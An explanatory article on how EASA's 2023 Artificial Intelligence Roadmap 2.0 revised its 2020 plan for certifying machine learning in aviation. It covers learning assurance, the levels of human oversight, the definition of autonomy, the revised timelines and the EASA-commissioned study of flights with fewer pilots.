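# EASA's Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0 and how it revised the 2020 plan

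## The 2020 plan and the problem it addressed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU body responsible for civil aviation safety. It develops common safety and environmental rules, inspects how member states apply them, and certifies new aircraft designs and their equipment before they enter service. National authorities keep many everyday tasks, such as licensing pilots. In February 2020 EASA published a plan for artificial intelligence in aviation, the Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0, and in May 2023 it replaced it with Roadmap 2.0. Neither is legally binding. Both address a technical problem with EASA's way of gaining confidence in aircraft software, which assumes that somebody wrote down, step by step, what the software should do, but nobody does this in machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from example data.

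### How EASA approves aircraft software

Engineers can estimate the rate at which a part will wear out and fail, and fit a spare. A design mistake has no such rate, because it is present in every copy of the system from the first flight and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions occur. EASA explained in a reply to industry comments that, for design mistakes, a safety target such as "extremely improbable" becomes a required level of confidence in the development process.

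This is called development assurance. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines it as all the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected their mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The concept entered the European rules for large aeroplanes in 2003, out of concern that older techniques might not cover complex systems, meaning those whose operation or failures people can hardly understand without analytical tools.

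Manufacturers usually show that software meets the rules by following a standard called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. EUROCAE, the industry body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published the European edition as *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012). EASA officially recognises the standard in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an "acceptable means of compliance", which is non-binding material that shows one accepted way to meet a rule. A manufacturer may choose another way, but must then convince EASA that the result is equally safe.

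Safety engineers first rate how severe the consequences of a failure would be, and that rating determines the software level, with A the strictest. The developer writes down what the software must do, breaks this into finer requirements and a design, and writes code to match. An inspector can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to the requirement that called for it. Validation checks that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification checks that the finished software meets them. The developer has to satisfy every objective for the software's level and show EASA the evidence. Much of what makes this evidence persuasive is the ability to trace code back to requirements, because this exposes any code that no requirement called for.

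### Where machine learning breaks the chain

In Roadmap 1.0, EASA (2020) listed camera-based detection of other aircraft among the applications that machine learning could make possible. EASA staff later examined a real system with its developer, the Swiss company Daedalean. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel pictures, and ordinary software cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights, then puts a box around each aircraft in a tile, labels it as fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone, and attaches a confidence value between 0 and 1. Ordinary software joins the boxes from successive pictures into tracks and passes these to the pilot or a flight computer.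 The system's advantage is that other aircraft need no equipment to be detected.

Engineers can state that the system must detect aircraft in its field of view and specify the exact conditions: good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the nose pitched no more than 30 degrees up or down. A programmer would normally break this requirement into finer ones and then write the code, but nobody knows how to write rules that pick out a distant helicopter from pixel values. So the developer collects images in which the aircraft are already marked, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its answers are close to the marks.

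In the notation of Cima and colleagues, *f* is a function that maps images to the aircraft in them and is too complex to program directly. The developer has pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), usually with some labelling noise, and uses them to train an approximation *f̂*. No individual weight corresponds to a particular requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) places the break here, because the training process and the weights now do the job of source code and the requirements document specifies neither.

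So a gap in the images can be a design error even if every line of code is faultless. Cima and colleagues write that "data and code drive the function instead of code only". Training also differs from compiling, the routine translation of source code into a form a machine can run. In a passage of their report quoted by Avionics International (2021), they point out that the whole training process influences the result, from the data down to the specialised hardware. EASA had recognised in 2020 that somebody would have to show that the data set was complete and correct, and that the existing standards gave no method for doing so.

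Trained networks are also harder to verify. One colour tile holds 786,432 values, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Much ordinary software has the same problem, but an engineer can read its code and reason about what happens between the tests, which is far harder with a trained network. EASA wrote that the output for any new input depends on how that input relates to the training data, and that the result can be difficult to predict or explain. If nearly all the training pictures showed small aeroplanes against clear sky, good scores on similar pictures would be weak evidence that the network could detect an aeroplane in front of a snowy ridge. EASA also warned that small variations in the input, perhaps too small for a person to notice, can change the output. In the camera's case, a slight change in haze might make a box disappear.

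In 2020 EASA described the problem as a lack of predictability. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so it returns the same boxes whenever it is shown the same picture. But nobody can foresee its answer to a picture that hasn't been tried, and repeating a test on the old picture doesn't help. Some writers, less exactly, describe the problem as a lack of determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* does so on the ground that DO-178C assumes the same input will always give the same output and that a trained network does not satisfy this. Systems that go on learning in service are a harder case, because the software itself keeps changing. EASA called them incompatible with current certification processes and thought their use might have to be restricted.

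EASA still expected development assurance to work above the network, where engineers state the intended function, and below it, for the hardware and core software that run it. Daedalean kept the camera's tracking in ordinary software, even though machine-learned alternatives exist, because that made the safety analysis easier. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites work in which conventional processes were enough for a few applications, such as recognising runway signs, up to level C, two steps below the strictest, but not at stricter levels. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, attribute the shortfall to data replacing requirements as the driver of development. The gap is therefore widest for the most critical functions, which presumably include a camera that steers an aircraft with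 no pilot to check it.

### What EASA proposed

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 to identify the opportunities and challenges, the effects on EASA's organisation, processes and regulations, and the actions to take. EASA told Avionics International that in 2019 it had received the first formal applications to certify AI-based aircraft systems, from companies that hoped for approval in 2025. EASA published the roadmap on 7 February 2020. Slides from EASA (2020) show that by November 2020 the task force's project team drew on several directorates, including certification and flight standards.

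The 2020 plan defined AI very broadly, as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human". Read literally, that might include a decades-old autopilot. The working scope was much narrower. EASA separated model-driven AI, such as expert systems that people still program in the traditional way, from data-driven AI, and concentrated on machine learning because traditional methods could not assess it. The scope also included combinations of model-driven and data-driven AI.

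For its idea of what acceptable AI would look like, EASA went outside aviation. The European Commission had set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, and on 8 April 2019 the group presented its guidelines, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises. They contain seven requirements:

- human oversight of the system
- technical robustness and safety
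- privacy and proper handling of data
- transparency about how the system works
- fairness, including the avoidance of biased results
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability for what the system does

The guidelines were non-binding, and the Commission invited regulators and others to try them out. EASA took up the invitation and made "AI trustworthiness" its umbrella term for the safety, security, human-factors and ethical conditions that an AI system must meet. It then planned to develop four bodies of guidance, called "building blocks", that would allow an applicant to demonstrate AI trustworthiness.

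The trustworthiness analysis connects the blocks to the guidelines. An applicant would go through all seven requirements and answer the questions each one raises before EASA evaluated the application. Some requirements were easy to translate, such as technical robustness and safety, which EASA tied directly to learning assurance, the second of its blocks. Others were harder to apply. EASA acknowledged that societal and environmental well-being would need dedicated guidance, and it is not obvious how fairness applies to a fuel-quantity sensor, another of the uses EASA had in mind for machine learning.

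Out of the oversight requirement EASA developed a classification by how much a human supervises the machine. It had three levels, the lower two with subdivisions, and EASA illustrated them with a flight crew:

| Level in Roadmap 1.0 | The flight-crew example |
|---|---|
| Level 1, assistance to human | AI helps the crew prepare and carry out the flight, for instance by picking out the most critical of the many notices about hazards on the route; later it may advise on decisions |
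| Level 2, human/machine collaboration | Human and machine divide the work much as two pilots do when one flies and the other monitors; the human keeps full responsibility, even where the machine performs the functions under supervision |
| Level 3, more autonomous machine | No human takes part in the operation itself; people remain involved in design and oversight |

The order matched the path most manufacturers were planning, from assistance towards autonomy. It is based on who does the work, not on how much harm a failure could do. In EASA's own example, sorting notices is a routine Level 1 task, yet EASA observed that errors in flight documentation can lead to significant safety issues.

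Because nobody can trace requirements into a network's weights, learning assurance checks the things that produce the weights. The checks cover whether the training images are complete and correct for the intended function, and whether the test images are independent of the training images but have a similar distribution. They also cover whether the developer has looked for bias, chosen suitable measures of error, and confirmed that the network keeps its properties on the aircraft's own computer. EASA's 2020 slides described the aim as ensuring that a machine-learning application "will behave as intended".

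Explainability, the third block, is the ability to give people an understandable account of how an AI application reached its output. EASA's example was an image classifier that told wolves from dogs fairly accurately, but did so by using the snow in the background. An accuracy score would not have revealed this, though an analysis of the features inside the network could. For the aircraft camera, Cima and colleagues describe a more modest aid, a small picture of each detected aircraft on the cockpit display so that the crew can confirm the detection by eye.

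The last block, safety risk mitigation, is for cases where it may not be possible to open the "AI black box" far enough. The designer then limits the damage a wrong output can do. A human can stay in command, a monitor can switch the AI off and hand over to a conventional backup, fixed rules can limit what the AI does, or an independent AI can monitor it. EASA also mentioned "licensing" an AI as a more distant prospect. Daedalean's camera has some of this protection by design, since it supplements an aircraft's existing traffic-avoidance system rather than replacing it.

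Every project would need the trustworthiness analysis. EASA pictured the other three blocks as dials, to be turned up or down according to the type of application, the criticality of the function and the strength of the mitigations. But in 2020 it had not yet determined, for example, how much explainability could make up for a weakness in learning assurance.

The main task was to develop the four blocks, which came under the first of five objectives, a human-centric framework for AI trustworthiness. The other four were to become a leading certification authority for AI, support European aviation's leadership in the field, contribute to an efficient European research agenda, and play an active part in the EU's AI strategy. EASA acknowledged that its staff, unlike industry's, did not build AI systems and risked falling behind the engineers whose work they had to judge. To help address this,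 it used partnership contracts with developers, including Daedalean.

The 2020 roadmap created no legal duties. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, called it "an initial proposal" in the foreword, and EASA announced it as a starting point and a basis for discussion with its stakeholders. It left the existing rules unchanged, and EASA thought those rules already left room for machine learning in aircraft design. EASA called the roadmap a living document and intended to amend it once a year, but the next version came out a little over three years later.

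## What EASA learned by 2023 and how it redrew the technical plan

EASA spent much of the time between the two roadmaps writing concept papers to guide applicants. Before any formal rule exists, these papers set out the technical requirements EASA expects to impose. Aviation Today (2021) reported on a draft for Level 1 in May 2021, and EASA completed the 174-page paper that December. EASA wanted it to show applicants early what they might have to prove, and to serve as a baseline for Levels 2 and 3. In February 2023, three months before Roadmap 2.0, EASA released a draft that also covered Level 2.

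### Research between the roadmaps

EASA also studied particular systems with their developers. Its 2020 study with Daedalean examined a landing aid that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. The study also outlined a process for developing trained networks, which EASA then adopted. The later study by Cima and colleagues, on the traffic-detection camera, covered moving a trained network onto aircraft hardware and the explanations people need from it.

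EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a property over a whole range of inputs instead of testing inputs one at a time. Their example was a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical component has left. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) still treats formal methods as a subject for investigation. EASA thought they might make up for the lack of coverage analysis, which engineers perform on ordinary code, but warned that they might not scale to larger problems.

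The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) was a broader research effort under the EU's Horizon Europe programme. It covered the completeness and representativeness of data, the robustness of trained models, and generalisation, the ability to perform well on inputs that were not in the training data (EASA, 2026).

EASA attributed Roadmap 2.0 to technological progress, the changed outlook of industry and its own work on the guidance, rather than to these studies. The roadmap cited the 2020 Daedalean study only for a definition of one type of neural network and did not mention Collins. It described MLEAP as a search for ways to meet the hardest objectives, and in March 2024 EASA was still counting on the project's results to complete its guidance. The studies probably influenced the roadmap through the concept papers, but this is an inference from the roughly fourteen pages EASA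 devoted to the landing aid in the February 2023 draft.

### The limits of machine learning

EASA's most important conclusion was that machine learning alone "may not always provide the necessary level of assurance" once a system makes decisions automatically, from Level 2 upwards. At Level 1, a pilot or controller can still reject a bad suggestion before it takes effect.

EASA also reported that aviation's safety standards were leading "certain applicants" towards knowledge-based AI, in which a program draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. It called this one of the main reasons for the revision. EASA didn't say how many applicants had switched, and machine learning was still the most common approach in the projects it received. Other companies were investigating hybrids of the two. For instance, a network might predict where two aircraft will be in ten minutes, while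 explicit rules determine whether that is too close. An inspector can read the rules, but somebody still has to show that they are complete. EASA was concerned about incomplete knowledge bases as well as incomplete data sets.

Over three years of writing guidance, EASA also learned that an AI system has a longer life cycle than an ordinary system. It starts earlier, because the way an organisation collects and governs its data affects what the network learns. EASA expected to set requirements for this stage, at least for the most critical uses, but left detailed guidance on data governance to a later concept paper. The life cycle also continues after approval. If a new kind of drone becomes common after the traffic camera enters service, the training images will no longer represent what is in the sky, and the developer may have to retrain the network even though it hasn't changed. Someone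 has to monitor the camera in service to notice this. EASA also anticipated new training requirements for engineers and for the pilots and controllers who use such systems.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and code down the left side and testing up the right. For machine learning EASA uses a W, because developers have to check the trained network before they install it and again afterwards. Conventional methods still apply at the top of the W, where engineers deal with the whole system. In Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, EASA set out the process in detail. For the traffic camera it would run roughly as follows:

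1. The developer writes requirements for the network and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. These include the exact conditions in which the network must work, which EASA calls the operational design domain. To the daylight and visibility limits for the whole system, the developer adds ranges for image brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. There are also requirements for the data, such as where the images came from and how accurately people labelled them.
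2. The developer collects and labels the images, then divides them into three sets. The training set shapes the network, the validation set helps the developer tune its settings, and the test set stays apart for measuring performance.
3. The developer chooses the type of network, the training algorithm and the measures of error.
4. Training adjusts the weights.
5. The developer measures the trained network's performance on the test set and checks that small changes in a picture do not cause large changes in the answer. This completes the first V.
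6. Engineers convert the network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits.
7. They test the converted network on that computer, since the conversion may have changed its behaviour.
8. After an independent check of the data and the training, engineers verify the network against the requirements from step 1 and return to conventional testing of the whole system.

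Developers usually go through parts of this several times. If the network keeps missing helicopters in front of snow, they can collect more such pictures and retrain it, or narrow the operational design domain to exclude snow.

Generalisation is especially hard to demonstrate. EASA wants applicants to bound how much worse the network might perform in service than in testing. Suppose, for example, that the network makes no mistakes on *n* test images, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 test images without a mistake support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below one in a thousand. A rate below one in a million would take three million images. Successive video frames look much alike, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent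 images.

EASA acknowledged that it did not yet have accepted ways to meet several objectives for the most critical functions. For aircraft systems, it would therefore not initially accept machine-learning components at the two strictest assurance levels, A and B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training data, only at the less strict level D.

### A wider scope and regrouped building blocks

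The 2020 roadmap defined AI in terms of emulating human performance. EASA replaced this with wording from the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which covered technology that, given objectives set by humans, can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. EASA described the new definition as even wider than the old one. The roadmap's technical scope also grew beyond machine learning and hybrids to include knowledge-based (often called symbolic) AI in its own right, and statistical methods such as Bayesian estimation, which revises a probability as new evidence comes in.

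The new definition, like the old one, could cover long-established software. In Issue 02, EASA wrote that it was not targeting already certified rule-based algorithms and promised to draw a boundary for each technique. It later dropped the separate statistical category. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list only machine learning, knowledge-based methods and hybrids of the two. Search and optimisation, formerly classed as statistical methods, are now classed as knowledge-based.

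EASA also regrouped two of its four building blocks. While preparing the Level 1 paper, it had realised that different people need different kinds of explanation. An engineer or accident investigator wants to know in detail how a network produced its output, whereas a pilot needs something brief enough to use in flight. EASA combined the detailed explanations with learning assurance in a block called AI assurance, which also covers recording data for monitoring and accident investigation. It moved explanations for pilots and controllers into a new block, human factors for AI. EASA said its work on Level 2 had shown a need for guidance on human factors well beyond explainability, including how people and AI systems should work as a team.

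The trustworthiness analysis remained the compulsory starting point, but it now explicitly included safety and security assessments as well as the ethical one. Risk mitigation changed little.

### New meanings for the sub-levels

EASA described the division of Level 2 as an additional split, but EASA had already divided it into 2A and 2B in 2020. What changed was the basis for the division:

| Sub-level | Roadmap 1.0 | Roadmap 2.0 |
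|---|---|---|
| 1A | Routine assistance | Human augmentation |
| 1B | Reinforced assistance | Assistance in making decisions and selecting actions |
| 2A | Human performs a function, machine monitors | Human and AI system cooperate |
| 2B | Machine performs a function, human monitors | Human and AI system collaborate |
| 3A | Level 3 not divided | AI system decides and acts, human can override it |
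| 3B | Level 3 not divided | AI system decides and acts, human cannot override it |

EASA distinguishes two kinds of human-AI teaming, cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI system helps a person achieve that person's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go, which requires good communication and a shared understanding of the situation. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI system manages the aircraft's speed while the pilot manages its attitude and trim.

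This makes the labels hard to compare across the two roadmaps. A system that monitors a pilot's flying and warns of mistakes fit Level 2A in the 2020 roadmap. Under the criteria in Issue 02, it would be Level 1 because the pilot still makes every decision.

An air traffic control tool illustrates the new scale. Suppose two aircraft will pass too close to each other unless somebody turns one of them or changes its altitude.

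- At 1A, the tool highlights the pair on the controller's screen and predicts when they will be closest. The controller works out what to do.
- At 1B, it also suggests solutions, such as turning one aircraft ten degrees left or stopping the other's climb. The controller picks one and gives the instruction.
- At 2A, the tool can send the instruction to the aircraft itself. The controller can check every decision and stop any action.
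- At 2B, the tool resolves some conflicts on its own initiative while the controller handles others. They can exchange tasks if one part of the airspace gets busy, and the controller can still intervene in any action.
- At 3A, the tool handles all the conflicts. A controller monitors from a distance and steps in when an alert sounds.
- At 3B, it does the same with nobody able to override it.

EASA classifies a system by the highest level it can reach, and the classification doesn't change during operation. A tool that usually makes suggestions but has a mode in which it sends instructions itself always counts as Level 2. When in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

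The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is not entirely clear. In one passage of Issue 02, EASA states that the human carries out all the actions at Level 1. In another, it allows some automatic action at Level 1 and treats this as irrelevant to the classification, yet it assigns a system that automatically carries out a human's decision to 2A. If a controller approves a turn and the tool then transmits it, an applicant could find support for either level, though in practice the advice to choose the higher one would lead to 2A.

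### Advanced automation and autonomy

In 2020 EASA defined autonomy as the ability to perform tasks in complex environments without human input. By that definition, a conflict-resolution tool at Level 3B would be autonomous.

Roadmap 2.0 defines autonomy much more narrowly, as the ability of a system to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Advanced automation, the new name for Level 3, means a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. If the 3B tool keeps aircraft apart in the airspace for which EASA approved it, that is advanced automation, however complicated its decisions. It would become autonomous if it could, by itself, extend its control to a neighbouring sector or adopt saving fuel as a goal.

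The distinction matters for certification because developers can test a system against specified conditions. If the system can change its own conditions, evidence gathered under the old ones may no longer apply. EASA judged that current technology could not provide the adaptability, rationality and handling of uncertainty that autonomous aviation products would need. It expected to have to divide Level 3 further if such products appeared.

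EASA took some time to use the terms consistently. Its February 2023 draft still labelled 3B "Autonomous AI", and the roadmap's timeline puts advanced automation and autonomous AI in a single step. By Issue 02, EASA had renamed 3B "non-supervised advanced automation".

### Later concept papers and the origin of Level 0

Issue 02 covered less than the roadmap's full scope. EASA added initial objectives for unsupervised learning but left out knowledge-based AI, Level 3 and systems that keep learning in service. It also postponed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This was a significant gap for air traffic control, where research groups were already studying the method for resolving conflicts.

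EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, which completes the technical scope planned in 2023. According to an unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA distinguishes two forms of oversight for Level 3, either by a person who intervenes only after an alert or by an independent technical system designed to do the job of a watchful human. EASA also proposes to lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. EASA had ruled out any such reduction for machine-learning components in Issue 02.

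In a paper presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA wrote that "the Roadmap distinguishes between four broad levels of AI", starting with Level 0. But Roadmap 2.0 has only three levels, and the scale in Issue 02 also begins at 1A. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) mentions only Levels 1 and 2 in its account of EASA's November 2025 draft specifications.

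The September paper's Level 0 most likely comes from Proposed Issue 03, a 2026 draft. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, that draft includes a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information in the background, without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. The September paper describes its Level 0 in almost the same terms, so EASA seems to have attributed a category from the draft to the 2023 roadmap. In the air traffic example, Level 0 would cover a network that cleans up radar data before any controller sees it. The nearest category under Issue 02 was 1A, which included support for acquiring and analysing information.

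## The new target dates and how they have held up

Both roadmaps include a timeline with two rows. One lists the guidance EASA planned to publish, and the other lists the dates by which industry expected to have its products ready.

| Milestone | Whose date | In 2020 | In 2023 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance, Level 1 | EASA | 2021 | 2021 | Published December 2021 |
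| First guidance, Level 2 | EASA | 2022 | 2023 | Draft February 2023, finished concept paper March 2024 |
| First guidance, Level 3 | EASA | 2024 | 2025 | Draft June 2026 |
| Final guidance, Levels 1 and 2 | EASA | 2026 | 2026 | Rules still in draft in September 2026 |
| Final guidance, Level 3 | EASA | 2028 | 2028 | Not yet due |
| First approvals, Level 1 | Industry | 2025 | 2025 | No public record of one |
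| Single-pilot airline flight | Industry | 2030 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Autonomous airline flight | Industry | 2035 | After 2050 | Not yet due |

### Why the forecasts moved further than the deadlines

EASA delayed its first guidance on Levels 2 and 3 by a year but kept the final deadlines, which cut the time between first and final guidance from four years to three. The expected dates for airline flight moved back further, by five years for single-pilot flight and at least fifteen for autonomous flight. EASA's final deadlines therefore became less urgent. Final Level 2 guidance was due four years before the first single-pilot airliners in the 2020 plan, and nine years before them in the 2023 plan.

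The date for autonomous flight moved partly because the definition changed. The 2020 forecast covered any airliner that flew with nobody involved in its operation. Such an airliner would now normally count as Level 3B, which EASA expected between 2035 and 2050. The date after 2050 applies only to autonomy under the narrower 2023 definition. For an airliner that flies itself, the delay may be well under fifteen years.

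EASA said it had based the 2020 dates on an initial forecast from the major companies in large commercial air transport and had always expected to adjust them. It saw some benefit in the "aggressive" schedule, which had prompted it to write guidance early enough for the first applicants. It put autonomy beyond 2050 because of the state of AI technology. It gave no comparable technical reason for the new date for single-pilot flight, only that the major companies now predicted 2035.

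EASA described the 2035 date as "not a formal target but rather a prediction". The prediction covered air traffic control as well as airliners, with "virtual co-controllers" helping to keep aircraft apart. The 2025 date for first approvals is also in the industry row. EASA can't approve a product until a company submits one with adequate evidence, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean EASA has missed a deadline.

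### EASA's own deadlines

The 2023 date for Level 2 was easy to meet because EASA already had a draft out for comment when it published Roadmap 2.0 in May that year. It published the finished paper, Issue 02, on 6 March 2024. EASA had promised a Level 3 draft for consultation in 2025 but released it in June 2026, at least five months late, and called it the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0.

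The "finalized guidance" due in 2026 was separate from Issue 02. Under the roadmap's action plan, EASA intended to produce it mainly through rulemaking, drawing on experience with the concept papers. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments on the first draft rules closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. EASA has very probably missed the 2026 date. Waller's slides from November 2025 already showed the consolidation phase, which includes this rulemaking, running until 2027. Final Level 3 guidance could still arrive in 2028, but EASA now has about two years between the draft and final versions instead of three.

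### The search for a first approval

Concept papers have no legal force, so EASA applied its guidance to real aircraft through a special condition, a technical requirement for a novel product feature that existing certification specifications do not cover. In SC-AI-01, the special condition it issued for machine learning in April 2022, EASA tells applicants to use the Level 1 concept paper. A company that wants to certify a machine-learning component must therefore address the paper's objectives. By May 2023, according to EASA, certification projects were already using the concept papers in this way.

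Daedalean had hoped to be early and, according to its website, planned to certify both its traffic detection and its visual landing guidance at level C in 2023. It planned to upgrade the landing system to level B in 2024 so that the system could control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. That upgrade would have conflicted with Issue 02, in which EASA declined for the time being to accept machine learning at levels A and B.

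EASA itself still expected an approval soon. At a conference in October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said EASA had a framework that would enable it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named two candidates for the following twelve months, first systems that warn of a runway overrun and then traffic detection.

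EASA approved a runway-overrun system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) describes it as using "predictive algorithms" to monitor the landing and alert the crew. These algorithms may not involve machine learning, because an ordinary program can estimate stopping distance from the aircraft's speed and position and the runway length. EASA's broad definition of AI might cover such a program, but there is no sign that EASA assessed this one as AI.

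There appears to be no public record of EASA approving any Level 1 machine-learning system in 2025 or 2026. An approval could have gone unnoticed, but the first company to receive one would have had strong reason to announce it. Waller's slides listed possible uses, such as detecting traffic and spotting runway debris, but named no approved product.

The systems shown at EASA's AI conference in Cologne in September 2026 were demonstrations. EASA had picked ten finalists from 50 submissions for a competition it called the AI Olympics. According to Ryan, one finalist, FOR-DEC AI from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information and compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot. That description would probably make it Level 1.

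### The study of smaller flight crews

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in turbojets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers had proposed two alternatives to EASA. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be in the cockpit from take-off to landing. EASA used EU research money to commission a study of whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The final reports are from June 2025.

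Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the cruise proposal in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They took a model of how two pilots handle a flight today and asked what would change with one pilot asleep, in scenarios ranging from a routine handover to an engine failure. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up. The other, in an A350 simulator, looked at normal flight and equipment failures. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including fifteen minutes to recover from sleep and a briefing before returning to duty.

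Incapacitation was one of the main hazards. A simulation study had found that pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. A pilot can see a colleague sweating or closing their eyes, and can ask a question if something seems wrong. Rutten and colleagues judged that sensors could not yet match this ability, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. Software that looks for illogical control inputs would be slow to help in cruise, because even a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time.

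Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a two-person crew. Earlier research had found that grogginess after sleep, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiments on failures, most pilots struggled to follow the rule that the newly woken pilot should stay out of decisions, and thought it particularly unrealistic when that pilot was the captain. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, but few pilots took part. Crews in that experiment also handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

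The lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated flight, a pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Toilet breaks are another problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours on average, so some would have to leave the controls before the other pilot was ready to take over.

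Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA added on its project page that they reached this conclusion using the current cockpit design as a reference and within the limits of the research. The manufacturers had not given details of their planned systems, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well those would work. The study therefore leaves open whether a redesigned cockpit could make up for the missing pilot.

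Flying with one pilot for the whole flight is harder still, because a pilot who collapses near the ground leaves almost no time to react. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of incapacitation, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time another pilot landed the aircraft safely.

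They concluded that a single-pilot airliner would have to be able to abort a take-off, choose an airport and land by itself. This makes the roadmap's 2035 forecast look more ambitious than its label suggests. EASA discussed single-pilot flight as a Level 2 application, though its timeline gives "Level 2 / 3A". But EASA classifies systems by the highest level they can reach, and its example of Level 3B is a system that keeps a flight safe after the loss of human oversight. An airliner that could land itself after its only pilot collapsed would seem to need Level 3B functions, which the roadmap placed between 2035 and 2050.

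### How manufacturers, unions and EASA read the result

Manufacturers argue that existing cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to handle long stretches of cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training can cover the remaining risks. Rutten and colleagues cite a 2022 presentation in which Airbus set out seven design aims. These include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, giving the pilot more help with system failures, and allowing a safe lavatory break on long flights. Because the study used today's cockpits as its reference, it gives manufacturers no reason to abandon these aims. The commercial attraction is flying long routes with fewer pilots, but Rutten and colleagues expected no such savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign that they would.

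Unions see the same result as grounds for stopping. In August 2025 the international federations of airline pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) submitted a paper to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* quotes the study's conclusion but goes further, calling the risks "beyond tolerable levels" and questioning whether anyone could ever manage them. The federations argue that the real motive is economic and that automation should support two pilots rather than replace one. They also point out that new pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight, an objection that better sensors would not resolve. The study's evidence supports their view of present cockpits, but not their doubt that technology could ever be good enough.

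In *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, Gilbert treated the result as a pause and applied EASA's conclusion to "one-pilot crew operations", although EASA's sentence was about the cruise proposal. On its project page, EASA described a change of direction. It would concentrate on advanced flight-deck technology for two-pilot crews, including systems that monitor alertness and reduce workload, and would consider smaller crews only after this "Smart Cockpit" had proved its safety benefit in normal two-pilot service.

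The study did not set a new date for single-pilot flight, and it did not affect the air traffic control part of the 2035 forecast. But manufacturers would now have to develop the new cockpits, get them approved and collect data from flights with two pilots before EASA considered changing the crew rules. All of that could conceivably happen by 2035 for the cruise proposal, though 2035 looks optimistic for a whole flight with one pilot.

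### The promised yearly revisions

In the foreword to Roadmap 2.0, Ky replaced the 2020 promise of yearly amendments with a promise to amend the roadmap "regularly". In August 2026, EASA still promised yearly amendments to Roadmap 2.0 on its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* web page. Roadmap 2.0 was still the current version that September, more than three years after its publication.

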